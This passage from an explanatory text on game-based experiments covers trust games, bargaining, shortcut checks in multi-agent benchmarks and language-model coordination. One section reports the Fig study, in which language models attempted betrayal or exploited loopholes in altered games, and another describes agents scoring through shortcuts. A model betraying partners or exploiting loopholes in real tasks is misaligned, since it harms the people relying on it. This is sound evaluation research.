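The calculation assumes that people are equally generous in all three versions, and two of the journal's referees questioned this. One suggested that a first mover who could receive money back might send less, because getting nothing would feel like a betrayal. The difference would then understate trust. Cox accepts this as a minor problem because the experiment found trust anyway.

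The other referee raises the more serious objection that the three versions might bring different ideas of fairness to mind, so that people follow a different rule of thumb in each. For example, a person who can only give or keep money may see the situation as a request for a donation. This could make the measured difference too large or too small, and the experiment can't show which. Cox replies that the method assumes stable preferences and that later researchers may want to test this assumption. *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf et al., 2006) also points out that the design treats trust and reciprocity as whatever is left after the subtraction.

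The evidence for reciprocity was weaker than the evidence for trust from the start. All three of Cox's statistical tests showed a clear difference in the amounts sent. For the amounts returned, one test showed a clear difference, one a borderline difference and one no difference. Based on the spread of the choices, the 95% range is roughly $0.40 to $4.30 for trust and $0.20 to $5.50 for reciprocity.

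Two later studies repeated the three games and found evidence of trust but no statistically significant evidence of reciprocity. Mayo, McCabe and Krueger (2017), in *Studying the Robustness of the Triadic Trust Design with Mechanical Turk Subjects*, recruited workers from an online job site. Drucker, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity*, recruited people in the United States online. These results don't show that reciprocity is absent, but they do make the original $2.88 an unreliable estimate of its size.

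Reciprocity may also depend on how much the first mover sent. Among Cox's second movers whose first mover sent the full $10, tripled to $30, five of 13 returned at least $10, compared with one of 13 when the same amount came from the experimenter. When the first mover sent $4 or less, three second movers returned less than their counterparts in the version without a first move, perhaps because they saw a small transfer as unfriendly. An average over all amounts combines these opposite reactions. In *Trust and reciprocity*, Di Bartolomeo and Papa (2016) collected choices in a way that accounted for the initial inequality, and the three-game design then did show reciprocity.

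Other experimenters have removed a player's intention in similar ways. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. Cox describes a 1995 experiment by Blount in which people rejected fewer proposals when the split was chosen at random than when it was chosen by the person who would benefit from it. At least some rejections are therefore a response to the proposer's choice as well as to the unequal amounts.

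### Replacing the opponent with a computer

Fairness also complicates the study of bargaining. *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction* (Johnson, Camerer and colleagues, 2002) examines why people offer each other more than game theory predicts. In the game it uses, two players have up to three rounds to agree on how to divide a sum of money. One player proposes a division. If the other player refuses, that player makes the next proposal, but the sum is smaller.

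Players can find the equilibrium by backward induction, which means working out the last round first. Suppose the sums are $5, $2.50 and $1.25. In the last round, the first player can keep essentially all of the $1.25, because the other player gets nothing by refusing. In the second round, the other player must therefore offer the first player $1.25 and can keep the remaining $1.25. In the first round, the first player can therefore offer $1.25 and keep $3.75.

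The equilibrium offer in the experiment was also $1.25, but people offered $2.11 on average, which is closer to an equal split of $2.50. They might have wanted to be fair, or they might not have worked out the equilibrium. To separate these explanations, Johnson and colleagues had people bargain with a computer that they knew would play the equilibrium. Nobody has much reason to be fair to a computer, so if fairness were the whole explanation, offers should have fallen to about $1.25.

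When a computer replaced the human opponent, the average offer fell only from $2.11 to $1.84, according to the earlier working paper by Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (1998). The equilibrium offer was $1.25, so the change removed 27 cents of an 86-cent gap. After the researchers taught people backward induction, offers to the computer fell another 62 cents to $1.22, slightly below the equilibrium. Johnson and colleagues conclude that limited calculation explains most of the gap and fairness some of it.

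Fairness probably doesn't explain all of the 27-cent difference. A person might refuse a low offer, while the computer was certain to accept an equilibrium offer, so a selfish player who expected people to refuse $1.25 would also offer more to a person than to the computer. A computer programmed to refuse offers as often as people do would remove the fairness motive but keep the risk of refusal.

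In *Introduction to Experimental Game Theory*, the same people played the computer for a few periods before they received training, so some of the later fall could come from practice rather than instruction. A group that kept playing the computer without instruction would show how much practice contributed.

The order of the changes could also matter. The researchers removed the human opponent before teaching backward induction, so they measured the 27-cent difference in people who mostly hadn't worked out the equilibrium. They also paired trained people with untrained people, and offers ended up halfway between the equilibrium and $2.11, or about $1.68. If trained players' own offers were close to that figure, facing a person instead of the computer raised offers by about 46 cents after training, compared with 27 cents before. That would be an interaction between the two changes, which subtraction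 assumes doesn't exist. It could have arisen because trained players realised that untrained ones might refuse an equilibrium offer.

### Recording what players look at

Besides comparing offers, Johnson and colleagues recorded which sums players looked at and for how long. They hid the sums for the three rounds on a computer display, and players could reveal any of them as often as they liked. Backward induction starts with the last sum, but players didn't look at the sums in that order, or for long enough to do the calculation, until they had received instruction.

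These records alone can't rule out fairness as an explanation, because someone who has already decided to offer half of the first sum has no reason to look at the other two. Fairness is a much less plausible explanation when the opponent is a computer, yet people playing against one still offered 59 cents more than the equilibrium. The records suggest that they did so because they were looking only a short way ahead.

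Players in this experiment can look without penalty and without changing the game, just as they can ask a question in Collaborative Battleship. Where they look is only partial evidence of what information they used. A player who never opened the last sum can't have worked backward from it, but one who opened it may not have known what to do with it.

### One problem in three forms

Researchers can make closer comparisons when they study computer programs, because they can give a program the same problem in several forms. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (Shen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called VHD-Play to study why language models that solve a problem on paper fail when they have to act it out. The problems, such as managing stock or deliveries, involve planning over several periods.

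Shen and colleagues begin with a mathematical problem, whereas designers usually build an interactive task and then decide how to score it. A computer picks the problem's numbers, such as the demand for each product, at random and calculates the best possible result. A language model then turns the problem into a story with at least ten tools, such as one for placing orders. For most types of problem, a program finally uses these tools to carry out the known solution and check that it earns the calculated result. In a later check of 80 tasks, the programs ran without errors and never earned more than the calculated best.

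A researcher who solves the problem first can score every form of it on the same scale. Otherwise, they would have to compare marks on a written test with profit in a game, and the difference would be meaningless.

In one inventory problem, the model runs a fictional warehouse that sells servo motors, optical encoders and thermal units for six days. The warehouse can store five of each, and a truck can bring six units a day for a fixed charge of 37.69 plus the price of the goods. Unsold stock costs money to keep, and missed sales carry a penalty. No unit is worth more than 9.22 to the warehouse, even counting the penalty it avoids, so an order of four or fewer units always loses money.

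The warehouse has an unreliable forecast for each product. For the encoders, the forecast for the six days is 1, 5, 2, 5, 1 and 2, but the true demand is 2, 3, 3, 4, 2 and 2. The model can check a product to see its true demand for all six days.

The best possible profit is 45.01. A simple default plan that trusts the forecasts and never checks them earns 22.74. The score measures how much of the distance between the two a player covers:

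score = (profit − 22.74) / (45.01 − 22.74)

A profit of 35 scores (35 − 22.74) / 22.27, or 0.55. Any profit below 22.74 scores zero. A score of zero means the player did no better than one who never looked for information, but it doesn't show how much worse the player did.

Shen and colleagues gave models each problem in three forms. In the written form, the model receives all the numbers and returns a complete answer. In the interactive form with the numbers shown, it knows the true demand from the start but has to place its orders through the tools, day by day. In the interactive form with the numbers hidden, it also has to find out the demand for itself. The model can use a calculation tool in all three. The researchers tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model from Alibaba, before and after training it on interactive tasks of this sort. These are its average scores on five types of problem:

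| Form of the problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Written out | 0.962 | 0.992 |
| Interactive, numbers shown | 0.231 | 0.875 |
| Interactive, numbers hidden | 0.204 | 0.815 |

Comparing the written form with the interactive form that shows the numbers measures how much the model's score drops when it has to act step by step. Before training, the drop was 0.731. Comparing the two interactive forms measures the further drop when it also has to find the numbers, which was only 0.027. The untrained model could solve the problems, so nearly all of its difficulty came from having to act step by step.

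One of the two losses is better isolated than the other. The interactive forms differ from each other only in whether the model sees the numbers at the start. The written form differs from both in several ways, because the model doesn't have to use the ordering tools, keep track of stock or carry out a plan over many turns. The figure of 0.731 therefore combines the effects of these difficulties. In one game about choosing items to stock, the untrained model found out the value of all eight items but planned each period separately, spent 27 of its 29 budget units in the first three of seven periods, and scored zero. The model failed at planning, although it could have solved the same problem in writing.

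### When the loss from hiding information grows

After training, the loss from having to act step by step fell from 0.731 to 0.117, but the loss from having to find the information rose from 0.027 to about 0.06. The model's score with the numbers hidden quadrupled, so the larger loss doesn't mean that training made it worse at finding information. The loss was small before training because the untrained model used the numbers so poorly that hiding them made little difference, and because scores can't go below zero, so a game already going badly couldn't score lower.

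Grand and colleagues found something similar when they replaced parts of a Battleship player: better questions helped Llama more once it could shoot well. The size of such an interaction can be calculated from four averages, by subtracting one difference from the other. Here it is

(0.875 − 0.815) − (0.231 − 0.204) = 0.033

If acquiring information and using it contributed separately to the score, this would be zero. The change varied by type of problem:

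| Problem | Loss from hiding the numbers, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Managing stock | 0.020 | 0.056 |
| Choosing items within a budget | 0.015 | 0.105 |
| Linear programming | 0.018 | 0.071 |
| Quadratic programming | 0.006 | 0.041 |
| Planning deliveries | 0.078 | 0.023 |

(Linear and quadratic programming are standard mathematical methods for dividing limited resources.) Planning deliveries is the exception. Its inclusion in the training doesn't explain why, since managing stock was included too. The small losses are also uncertain because they come from one training run and one round of testing.

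A small loss from hiding the numbers doesn't show that a model seeks information only when it is worth having, either. In the inventory problem, checking a product uses up a turn but costs no money, so the model should check everything. Some other tasks charge for each inspection. In one, the untrained model found the option it eventually chose, worth 93.29, after two cheap inspections but went on to inspect all 14 options. It paid 134 and lost 40.71 overall. The trained model stopped after eight inspections, paid 27 and netted 66.29 from the same choice.

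Across 100 tasks of this type, however, training raised the average score only from 0.310 to 0.376. Shen and colleagues ran these tasks only in the interactive form with information hidden, so we can't tell how much of the remaining shortfall comes from looking badly and how much from choosing badly. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable, because a score of 1 requires inspecting only the best option, which a player could do only by luck. Training also improved results on several outside tasks, but it did little to improve decisions about when to stop looking.

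### Generating altered games and their controls

Building a matched control by hand takes time. *Fig* (Gu, Wang and Ouporov, 2026) introduces a system, also called Fig, that automates much of the work. The system starts from a description of a behaviour, such as cooperation or betrayal. It chooses from 135 existing text games or invents new ones, then alters them to give players an opportunity for that behaviour. It can change a game's rules, the other players or what the tested model is told. Where possible, it also produces a control without the alterations.

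Gu and colleagues tested five language models on 204 altered games, three times each, for six kinds of behaviour. They used another language model and some automatic checks to judge whether the tested model had attempted the behaviour. On average, the tested models attempted it in 45.2% of games. This figure alone doesn't show how much the alterations changed the models' behaviour, because players may cooperate or betray each other in the original games too.

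Only 60 of the altered games had a valid control, and 57 of those produced usable judgements. In those 57, the models attempted the behaviour 10.9 percentage points more often than in the controls, with a 95% interval of 4.2 to 18.1. The paper's abstract gives this as "10.9%", which readers could mistake for a proportional increase. If the same rise held for all 204 games, the alterations would account for about a quarter of the attempts.

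The average over games with controls might not hold for all the games. Some alterations, such as adding a loophole, create the entire opportunity, so the original game has nothing to compare. Every attempt in such a game depends on the alteration, so the average could understate the effect. Subtracting 10.9 from 45.2 also doesn't give the rate in the controls, because the two figures describe different sets of games.

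The judge's mistakes also affect the two figures differently. If the judge is wrong with probability *e*, whether or not an attempt took place, its mistakes distort each rate in the same way as the Spotter's mistakes in Battleship. Subtracting the control removes the part of the distortion that both rates share, but the difference still shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2*e*. When people checked 57 cases, the judge was wrong in seven. At that error rate, a measured rise of 10.9 points would correspond to a real rise of 14.5 points.

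### How much the controls change at once

A more basic difficulty is that the controls usually differ from the altered games in several features. In one auction, players have 100 coins to bid on three items. The original rules reject bids of 70, 70 and 0 because they total more than 100, while the altered rules check each bid separately and accept them. In the altered version, the tested model is also told about the new rule, and a script replaces the other bidder, which is normally a language model. Gu and colleagues say that the comparison measures the combined effect of these changes.

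Of Fig's 177 altered games based on existing games, 168 combine at least two kinds of alteration, and about a third combine changes to the rules, the opponents and the instructions. To find out which of these three changes mattered, a researcher could run every combination of them, which makes eight versions of each game. That would also reveal interactions, such as a loophole that models use only when the instructions mention it.

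Another of the study's results shows why instructions need to be separated from rules. Gu and colleagues normally told the models to play to win. When they also encouraged the models to explore how the game worked, the attempt rate rose from 47.3% to 57.1% on the games they could compare, without any change to the games. This rise is nearly as large as the average rise over the controls.

A control can also fail to match if its opponents seem more or less natural than those in the other version. Human reviewers judged only 13 of 30 games with fully scripted opponents to be realistic. Gu and colleagues then built hybrid opponents, which follow a script at the moments that matter for the experiment and let a language model choose their actions the rest of the time. Reviewers judged 29 of 30 games with these opponents to be realistic.

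The improvement is less certain than it appears. The two original reviewers agreed on only 14 of the 29 scripted games that both assessed and 18 of the 28 hybrid ones, and a third reviewer settled the rest. Among the games that both had labelled either realistic or unrealistic, they agreed about as often as they would by chance. The scripted sample also covered 30 different games, while the hybrid sample covered six games played five times each, so some of the difference could come from the choice of games. Testing both kinds of opponent in the same games would show how much.

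## Checking that a game cannot be won without the mechanism

A matched control can show that a feature of a game changes how players behave, but it can't show that players need the mechanism under study to do well. A program that learns whatever raises its score may find a shortcut, which is a way to score well without using the mechanism the game was meant to test. Designers look for shortcuts by changing what players can see, remember or rely on, and checking whether scores change.

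| Change to the players | What it suggests if scores stay the same |
|---|---|
| They see nothing | Success doesn't depend on observation |
| They see only a clock and their own identity | A fixed sequence of moves is enough |
| They have no memory | The current view is enough |
| They play with unfamiliar partners | They don't rely on a private convention |
| They see everything | The hidden information doesn't matter |

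(AsymPuzl's single-player check worked the other way round, by removing the need to communicate.)

Designers usually train new players under the restriction instead of restricting trained ones, except when they change the partners. This is because a player that has always relied on what the restriction removes would fail without it, even if a good strategy existed that didn't need it. If a restricted player does well, that proves there is a shortcut, but poor play is weaker evidence that there is none, because the player may only have failed to find it.

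### Winning battles with only a clock

For years, researchers used the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) to test teamwork under partial observability. It consists of 14 battles in the video game StarCraft II. The game's own software controls the enemy, and a separate program controls each soldier on the other side. Each program receives information only about what is near its soldier and can't send messages. By 2022, programs trained with the leading methods won most of these battles almost every time.

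*SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) trained players that saw only how much time had passed and which soldier they controlled. Each SMAC battle starts with the same soldiers in the same places. If the enemy also responds the same way every time, some fixed list of moves is as good as any policy that observes the battle.

Players that could see only the clock did worse overall than ordinary players, but they won just as often in several battles and still won a lot in others. In one battle, where two soldiers face sixty-four, these clock-only players learned nothing with a training method called MAPPO but did well with another, QMIX. A researcher who had tried only MAPPO would have concluded that players needed to see the battle to win it. Clock-only players failed under both methods in only four of the 14 battles.

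Ellis and colleagues also looked at QMIX's running estimate of the reward the team could still expect. They trained a second network to reproduce these estimates from the time alone. For most of a battle, its error was 5 to 10% of the average estimate. This is weaker evidence than the wins, because a small error could still hide the difference between a good move and a bad one.

The new version, SMACv2, randomises the soldiers' types and starting positions for each battle. The two armies either face each other in mirror image, or one surrounds the other. No player that saw only the clock learned a good policy on any of the new maps, including those where ordinary players often won.

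SMACv2 players therefore have to look at the battle, but they may not need to know what their teammates see. In *AgentMixer*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained a version of MAPPO whose players saw the full state of the battle, even during testing. These players won about as often as players with the normal, partial view, which suggests that hidden information causes little of the difficulty. Li and colleagues conclude that global information isn't important in SMACv2, which may go slightly too far, since they compared the two views using only one training method, and players who see more also have more to learn.

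Soldiers can see further than they can shoot, and the armies start close together, so a soldier can usually find a target without help. Ellis and colleagues had anticipated this problem and built a harder variant, with six soldiers against five enemies, in which only the first soldier to spot an enemy can see it. The other five never see that enemy, even at close range. Players struggled to reach even modest win rates under this rule, but came close to solving some of the maps when everyone could see every enemy in range.

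This variant also leaked information at first. SMAC gives each player a list of the attacks currently possible, and hiding the enemies made little difference until Ellis and colleagues removed that list. They think players had learned to favour attacking in general and relied on the list to rule out targets that were too far away.

### Players who made themselves predictable

A shortcut can also come from the payoff. In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (multi-agent reinforcement learning), Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) designed the Prediction Game to require players to model one another. On each turn, four players choose one of four actions each and predict what the other three are choosing. They can see what their two neighbours did on the previous turn. All four receive the same reward, which depends on how many of the predictions are right.

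Some players had memory, some had none, and others were blind, meaning they received no information about their neighbours, the game or their own past actions. After training the players, Tessera and colleagues replaced two of the four with programs that followed a fixed pattern.

| Type of player | Score with training partners | Score with two partners replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted, with memory | 9.97 | 4.80 |
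| Sighted, without memory | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Blind, with a memory network | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Blind, without memory | 9.23 | 4.62 |

The blind players did so well because the players had become predictable. If a player chooses action 2 on 40% of turns and each of the other three actions on 20%, its partners' best strategy is to always predict action 2. Once they do, the player can raise everyone's reward by choosing action 2 more often, until it chooses nothing else. Each player settles into a habit that the others learn, so they don't need to watch each other. Records of the trained players' actions show them sticking to such patterns.

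Even the sighted players made little use of what they saw. Tessera and colleagues measured the mutual information between observations and actions, which is how many bits of uncertainty about a player's choices disappear if you know what it saw. The values were low against a maximum of 8 bits. A player chooses one action and makes three predictions, each from four options, so the maximum is four choices at 2 bits each.

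The fall in scores with new partners is about what guessing would produce. If a trained player still predicts its one remaining partner perfectly and is right about each newcomer a quarter of the time, its accuracy is

(1 + ¼ + ¼) / 3 = ½

Halving the original scores would give between 4.5 and 5, and the actual scores were slightly lower. The sighted players had no clear advantage here, because they had never needed to learn anything from what they saw.

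Tessera and colleagues then trained new players from the start with two fixed partners. These partners cycled through the actions, each at its own speed, and began every game at a random point in the cycle. If a partner plays 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 and so on, a blind player can predict its action a quarter of the time. A player that sees the last action but remembers nothing can guess that the partner will repeat it, which is right two times in three. A player with memory can count the repetitions and soon be right every time.

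Players with memory learned to predict the cycles, players without memory did worse, and blind players failed. The players' actions also depended much more on what they saw and remembered than the earlier players' had. The networks were of the same types as before, so the earlier players had ignored their partners because the game allowed it, not because they could not learn from them.

Rivals would have no reason to cooperate in this way. If each player gained points for predicting an opponent and lost points when the opponent predicted them, a player who always chose action 2 would keep losing points. InfoChess is a contest between rivals, so neither player benefits from leaving their king in view. But competition can make observation useless. In a Prediction Game between two rivals, the equilibrium is to choose at random, and nobody can predict a random choice more than a quarter of the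 time. A competitive game therefore needs some predictability that players can't remove by randomising, such as the rule in InfoChess that a king moves only one square at a time.

### Unfamiliar partners and unfamiliar situations

Players who do well with the partners they trained with (self-play) but badly with partners trained separately (cross-play) seem to depend on a private convention. They may instead do badly because the new partner leads them into situations they have never encountered.

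*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis et al., 2025) separates these explanations with a small example called the Button Game. Alice sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button is connected to two bulbs, and the animal determines which one lights. The third button, for example, might light bulb 5 for a cat and bulb 6 for a dog. Whichever button she presses, an odd-numbered bulb means one animal and an even-numbered bulb means the other. Bob sees which bulb is lit and guesses the animal. The pair gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong.

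Alice and Bob don't need a convention, because the bulb always gives the answer. Yet when Gessler and colleagues trained ten pairs separately, each Bob guessed perfectly with his own Alice and did badly with the other Alices. Each Alice had settled on particular buttons, so her Bob never learned what the other bulbs meant. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random guessed perfectly with everyone.

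The same problem affected Overcooked, a popular test of cooperation based on a video game. Two cooks, who can both see the whole kitchen, collect onions, cook soup and deliver it. Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents in the usual way and ten from a wider range of starting positions. They collected these positions by having the agents play one another and saving every tenth moment of play. Each agent then practised from the saved positions, but only with a copy of itself, so it couldn't form a convention with the others. They repeated this process ten times during training.

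| Kitchen | Self-play, usual training | Cross-play, usual training | Self-play, wider training | Cross-play, wider training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Two of the kitchens had almost no gap to begin with, probably because there are few good ways to work in them. In the others, wider training raised cross-play scores substantially. Gessler and colleagues conclude that most of the gap came from unfamiliar situations and that Overcooked is a poor test of coordination with strangers. The evidence is strongest for Forced Coordination, where the gap shrank by 87%. In Coordination Ring it shrank by only 40%, so conflicting conventions may explain some of the gap that remained.

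The saved positions also came from games between the same ten agents that later played the cross-play matches, so each agent had practised from positions that its future partners helped create. Testing the agents with an eleventh, trained separately, would show whether the improvement extends to unfamiliar partners.

### Redesigning the kitchen

Gessler and colleagues then designed OvercookedV2 so that familiarity with the kitchen would not be enough. Cooks see only a small area around them. The game picks a recipe at random, and in the new kitchens only one cook can see it, so that cook has to get the information to the other. Delivering the wrong dish loses points. There are three types of kitchen, each with a simple and a more complex layout:

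- In *Grounded Coordination*, the cook who knows the recipe can press a button that shows it to the other cook. Pressing the button loses a few points, but its meaning is clear to anyone.
- In *Test-Time Protocol Formation*, there is no such button, but both cooks learn whether each delivery was correct. They can use this to work out the meaning of each other's signals during the game.
- In *Demo Cook*, the informed cook can show the recipe only by starting to cook it, and the other has to understand the demonstration.

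| Kitchen | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play after wider training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, simple | 154 | −55 | −17 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | 164 | −12 | −16 |
| Test-Time Protocol, simple | 145 | −81 | −55 |
| Test-Time Protocol, wide | 194 | −30 | −12 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 172 | 36 | 112 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 195 | 40 | 60 |

Recordings of the games show why cross-play scores were so low. During training, agents had agreed, for example, that an ingredient on the middle counter stood for a certain recipe. With a new partner, they either stopped working or repeatedly delivered the wrong dish.

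In most of the new kitchens, practising from more positions helped much less than in the original game, so these kitchens do seem to test communication. The exception is the simple Demo Cook kitchen, where the extra practice cut the gap from 138 points to 54, about the same proportion as in Counter Circuit. A large part of Demo Cook's difficulty therefore still comes from unfamiliar situations.

Two methods designed for play with strangers also fell well short of the self-play scores. Other-Play randomly relabels interchangeable things, such as ingredients, during training so agents can't attach a meaning to any one of them. Fictitious Co-Play trains an agent with a varied group of partners. Neither scored above 62 in cross-play in any kitchen.

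### An audit of 37 scenarios

*Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) later applied tests like these to 37 scenarios from commonly used cooperative games. A Dec-POMDP is the standard mathematical model of a team whose members each see only part of the situation. In theory, such teams need memory, because what a player saw earlier may reveal what it can't see now.

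Their memory test trains players with and without memory in matched pairs, ten of each, and compares their average scores:

Δ = *J*(with memory) − *J*(without memory)

Here *J* is the average score after training. A scenario passes if a statistical test finds that Δ is reliably above zero and the players with memory also use it when they act. To check the latter, Tessera and colleagues measure how much a player's memory reveals about its next action beyond what its current view reveals:

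I(*M*; *A* | *O*) = H(*A* | *O*) − H(*A* | *O*, *M*)

*M* is the player's memory, *A* is its action and *O* is its current observation. H(*A* | *O*) is the uncertainty about the action that remains if you know the observation, and H(*A* | *O*, *M*) is what remains if you also know the memory.

For example, against the partner that repeats each action three times, a player with memory predicts another repetition two thirds of the time and a change one third of the time. If you know only the last action the player saw, your uncertainty about its prediction is 0.92 bits. Also knowing its count of the repetitions reduces that uncertainty to zero, so the measure is 0.92 bits.

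| Game | Scenarios where memory helped |
|---|---|
| Multi-Particle Environments (simple tasks with moving dots) | 3 of 3 |
| SMAX, a faster version of SMAC, older maps | 9 of 9 |
| SMAX, SMACv2-style maps | 3 of 3 |
| MaBrax (each player controls part of a robot's body) | 1 of 5 |
| Hanabi | 0 of 1 |
| Overcooked | 0 of 5 |
| OvercookedV2 | 0 of 11 |

Memory improved scores in only 16 of the 37 scenarios, although players used it in all 37 according to the information measure. A player can use memory without benefiting from it. For example, a cook who alternates between two equally good pots has to remember which one they used last, so the measure is 1 bit, but always using the same pot might score just as well.

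The finding that every player used memory is also less certain than it sounds. Estimates of this measure tend to be above zero even when there is no real connection, so Tessera and colleagues compared each one with estimates from shuffled actions. They counted any result above the shuffled average as evidence of memory use, but about half of purely random results would also be above it. They also took the highest value across several players and training methods, which makes it more likely that a result passes by chance.

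Memory may have helped players on the older SMAX maps by letting them count turns, which has little to do with hidden information. Fixed sequences of moves had won many of the original SMAC battles, and a player that can't see a clock could use memory to keep its place in such a sequence. A researcher could test this by giving the players without memory a clock.

The result for Hanabi is the most surprising, because researchers have long used this card game to study reasoning about others. Players see their teammates' cards but not their own, and have to learn about their own from a limited number of hints. Players with memory scored only 0.28 points higher than those without, out of a possible 25, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. In these 2025 experiments, players could see every discarded card, so they had less to remember.

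A more basic limit, which Tessera and colleagues acknowledge, is that their tests measure what trained players do, not what the game requires. They used two standard training methods, and better methods might produce players that benefit from memory. The result also depends on who the partners are. In the Test-Time Protocol kitchens, a cook who works with a stranger has to remember which signals led to correct deliveries, but the audit paired players with the partners they had trained with, who already shared a code. Memory didn't help those teams in OvercookedV2, but it would probably help two strangers in the same kitchen.

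### Programs that language models wrote

OvercookedV2 was soon solved. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, November 2026) reported that language models can write programs that cooperate with partners the programs have never met, which is called "zero-shot coordination". A model received the rules of a game and had up to two hours to write a program to play it, test the program against a copy of itself and improve it. The instructions said that the program's real partners would come from separate runs. The finished program then played without help from the model. Each model did this six times, with differently worded instructions and no access to its other runs.

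Besides OvercookedV2, Chirra and colleagues used Hanabi and a card game called Yokai. Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2026) had turned Yokai into a test in *The Yōkai Learning Environment* because the best methods scored almost perfectly in Hanabi cross-play, which left little room to compare them.

In the smaller version of Yokai, nine cards of three colours lie face down, and the team has to group them by colour. On each turn, a player looks at two cards in secret, moves one card, and then either reveals a hint card or places a revealed one on a face-down card. Hints can show several colours and don't have to be true. A player can end the game at the start of a turn. If the cards are correctly grouped, the team earns 5 points for each hint card still face down and 2 for each one revealed but not placed. If the grouping is wrong, the team earns nothing.

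Players in Yokai can score well only if they learn from each other's moves. Suppose a player knows that one card is blue, and sees a partner look at that card and another, then move them together. The player can infer that the second card is also blue without using a turn to look at it. Ruhdorfer and colleagues found that methods with almost no gap between self-play and cross-play in Hanabi had a clear gap in Yokai, and that the methods ranked differently in the two games. Success in Hanabi had therefore partly reflected how well a method suited that particular game.

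The programs written by the two strongest models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, beat every earlier method in cross-play on both OvercookedV2 and Yokai.

| Game | Best earlier method | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, simple | 46 | 137 | 134 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | 83 | 150 | 130 |
| Test-Time Protocol, simple | 7 | 155 | 172 |
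| Test-Time Protocol, wide | 23 | 177 | 218 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 112 | 191 | 196 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 62 | 211 | 203 |
| Yokai, nine cards, perfect memory | 4.8 | 7.3 | 7.0 |
| Yokai, nine cards, imperfect memory | 0.3 | 6.5 | 6.9 |
| Yokai, sixteen cards, perfect memory | 0.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

In the nine-card game with imperfect memory, both models' programs also scored above the 5.7 that pairs of people averaged over 25 games. Weaker models did much worse. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna's programs averaged 4 in the wide Test-Time Protocol kitchen.

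### Mastered, recalled or bypassed

These scores have three possible explanations. The models may have worked out how to cooperate with a stranger, they may have reproduced solutions from their training data, or their programs may have succeeded by relying on habits that all the models share.

Chirra and colleagues tested whether the models remembered the games by asking about them. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six OvercookedV2 kitchens and scored zero on questions about their layouts and the difficulties they pose. Claude Fable 5.1 named all six and scored 0.35 out of 1 on questions about the difficulties and how to overcome them. No model reproduced a layout exactly.

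A model that can't answer questions about a game might still recognise the game from its rules, so Astra's failure on the questions doesn't rule out recall. Comparing the two models is more informative. Fable scored 0.66 overall on the questions and Astra scored 0.10, yet their programs had similar average cross-play scores over the six kitchens, roughly 175 for Fable and 170 for Astra. If remembered solutions explained the results, Fable should have had a much larger lead.

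Chirra and colleagues also built two new kitchens, Block Grid and Pipeline Cook, which the models can't have seen. Astra's programs scored 74 in self-play and 66 in cross-play in Block Grid, and 81 and 77 in Pipeline Cook. Agents trained in the ordinary way scored 90 and 31 in Block Grid, and 80 and 36 in Pipeline Cook. These results make it unlikely that the models simply recalled solutions to OvercookedV2.

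Hanabi is different because people have written a lot about how to play it. Many players follow a published set of conventions, and the four models tested could recall 83 to 89% of its basic rules. Chirra and colleagues paired their programs with a bot that follows these conventions. Before Fable was given the conventions, its programs averaged 14.9 points with the bot, while programs that had learned Hanabi from scratch averaged 4 to 6. Programs from separate training runs of one of these from-scratch methods averaged 24.4 with each other but only 4.4 with the bot. Recall probably explains much of Fable's advantage. When Fable was given the conventions in writing, its average rose to 20.3, close to the 21.1 that the bot scores with itself.

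Shared habits are harder to rule out. Six programs written by one model may use the same signals without having agreed on them, because the same training lies behind all six. Programs by Astra and Fable also worked well together, but both models learned from human writing. Chirra and colleagues accept that this shared knowledge may help, and point out that people also rely on it when they cooperate with strangers. Whether it counts as a shortcut depends on the purpose of the test. A signal that most people would understand is useful in a kitchen with people, but a program that relies on one hasn't shown that it can learn a partner's unusual signals.

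Another of their experiments suggests that shared habits don't fully explain the programs' success with strangers. They told the models to aim for the highest self-play score instead of preparing for strangers, and the stronger models then scored higher in self-play but had a larger gap between self-play and cross-play. The models had the same habits under both instructions, so success with strangers must depend partly on deliberate preparation.

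Reading the programs gives evidence that a score can't. Chirra and colleagues found code that signals which convention a player intends to use, detects when the partner departs from it and switches to a new one. That is the mechanism the Test-Time Protocol kitchens were meant to require. The programs were less successful in Hanabi, where Astra's averaged 19.4 in cross-play against 24.4 for the best method trained from scratch. Chirra and colleagues suspect that it is hard to write code that keeps a belief up to date over a long game.

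The evidence for OvercookedV2 therefore favours mastery over recall, but the mastery is mainly that of the model that wrote the program. The program only carries out the model's prepared plan for dealing with strangers. Researchers could test how much these plans depend on shared habits by pairing the programs with partners built to use the opposite signals. They could also delete the part of a program that records past deliveries and rerun the program. If its score in the Test-Time Protocol kitchens stayed the same, it did not need to learn its partner's signals to achieve that score.

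## What changes when people must be able to play

A game that people can play usually gives researchers less control than one built only for programs. Researchers can retrain a program without its memory, hide the board from it, or have it play ten thousand games overnight, but people get bored, misread rules and bring habits from other games.

### What people add and what they cost

Designers accept this loss partly because a program's score means little without a human score to compare it with. Recorded human games can also be reused. Lupu and colleagues replayed ten human games of Decrypto with different models taking one player's place. And a program meant to cooperate with people eventually has to be tested with them.

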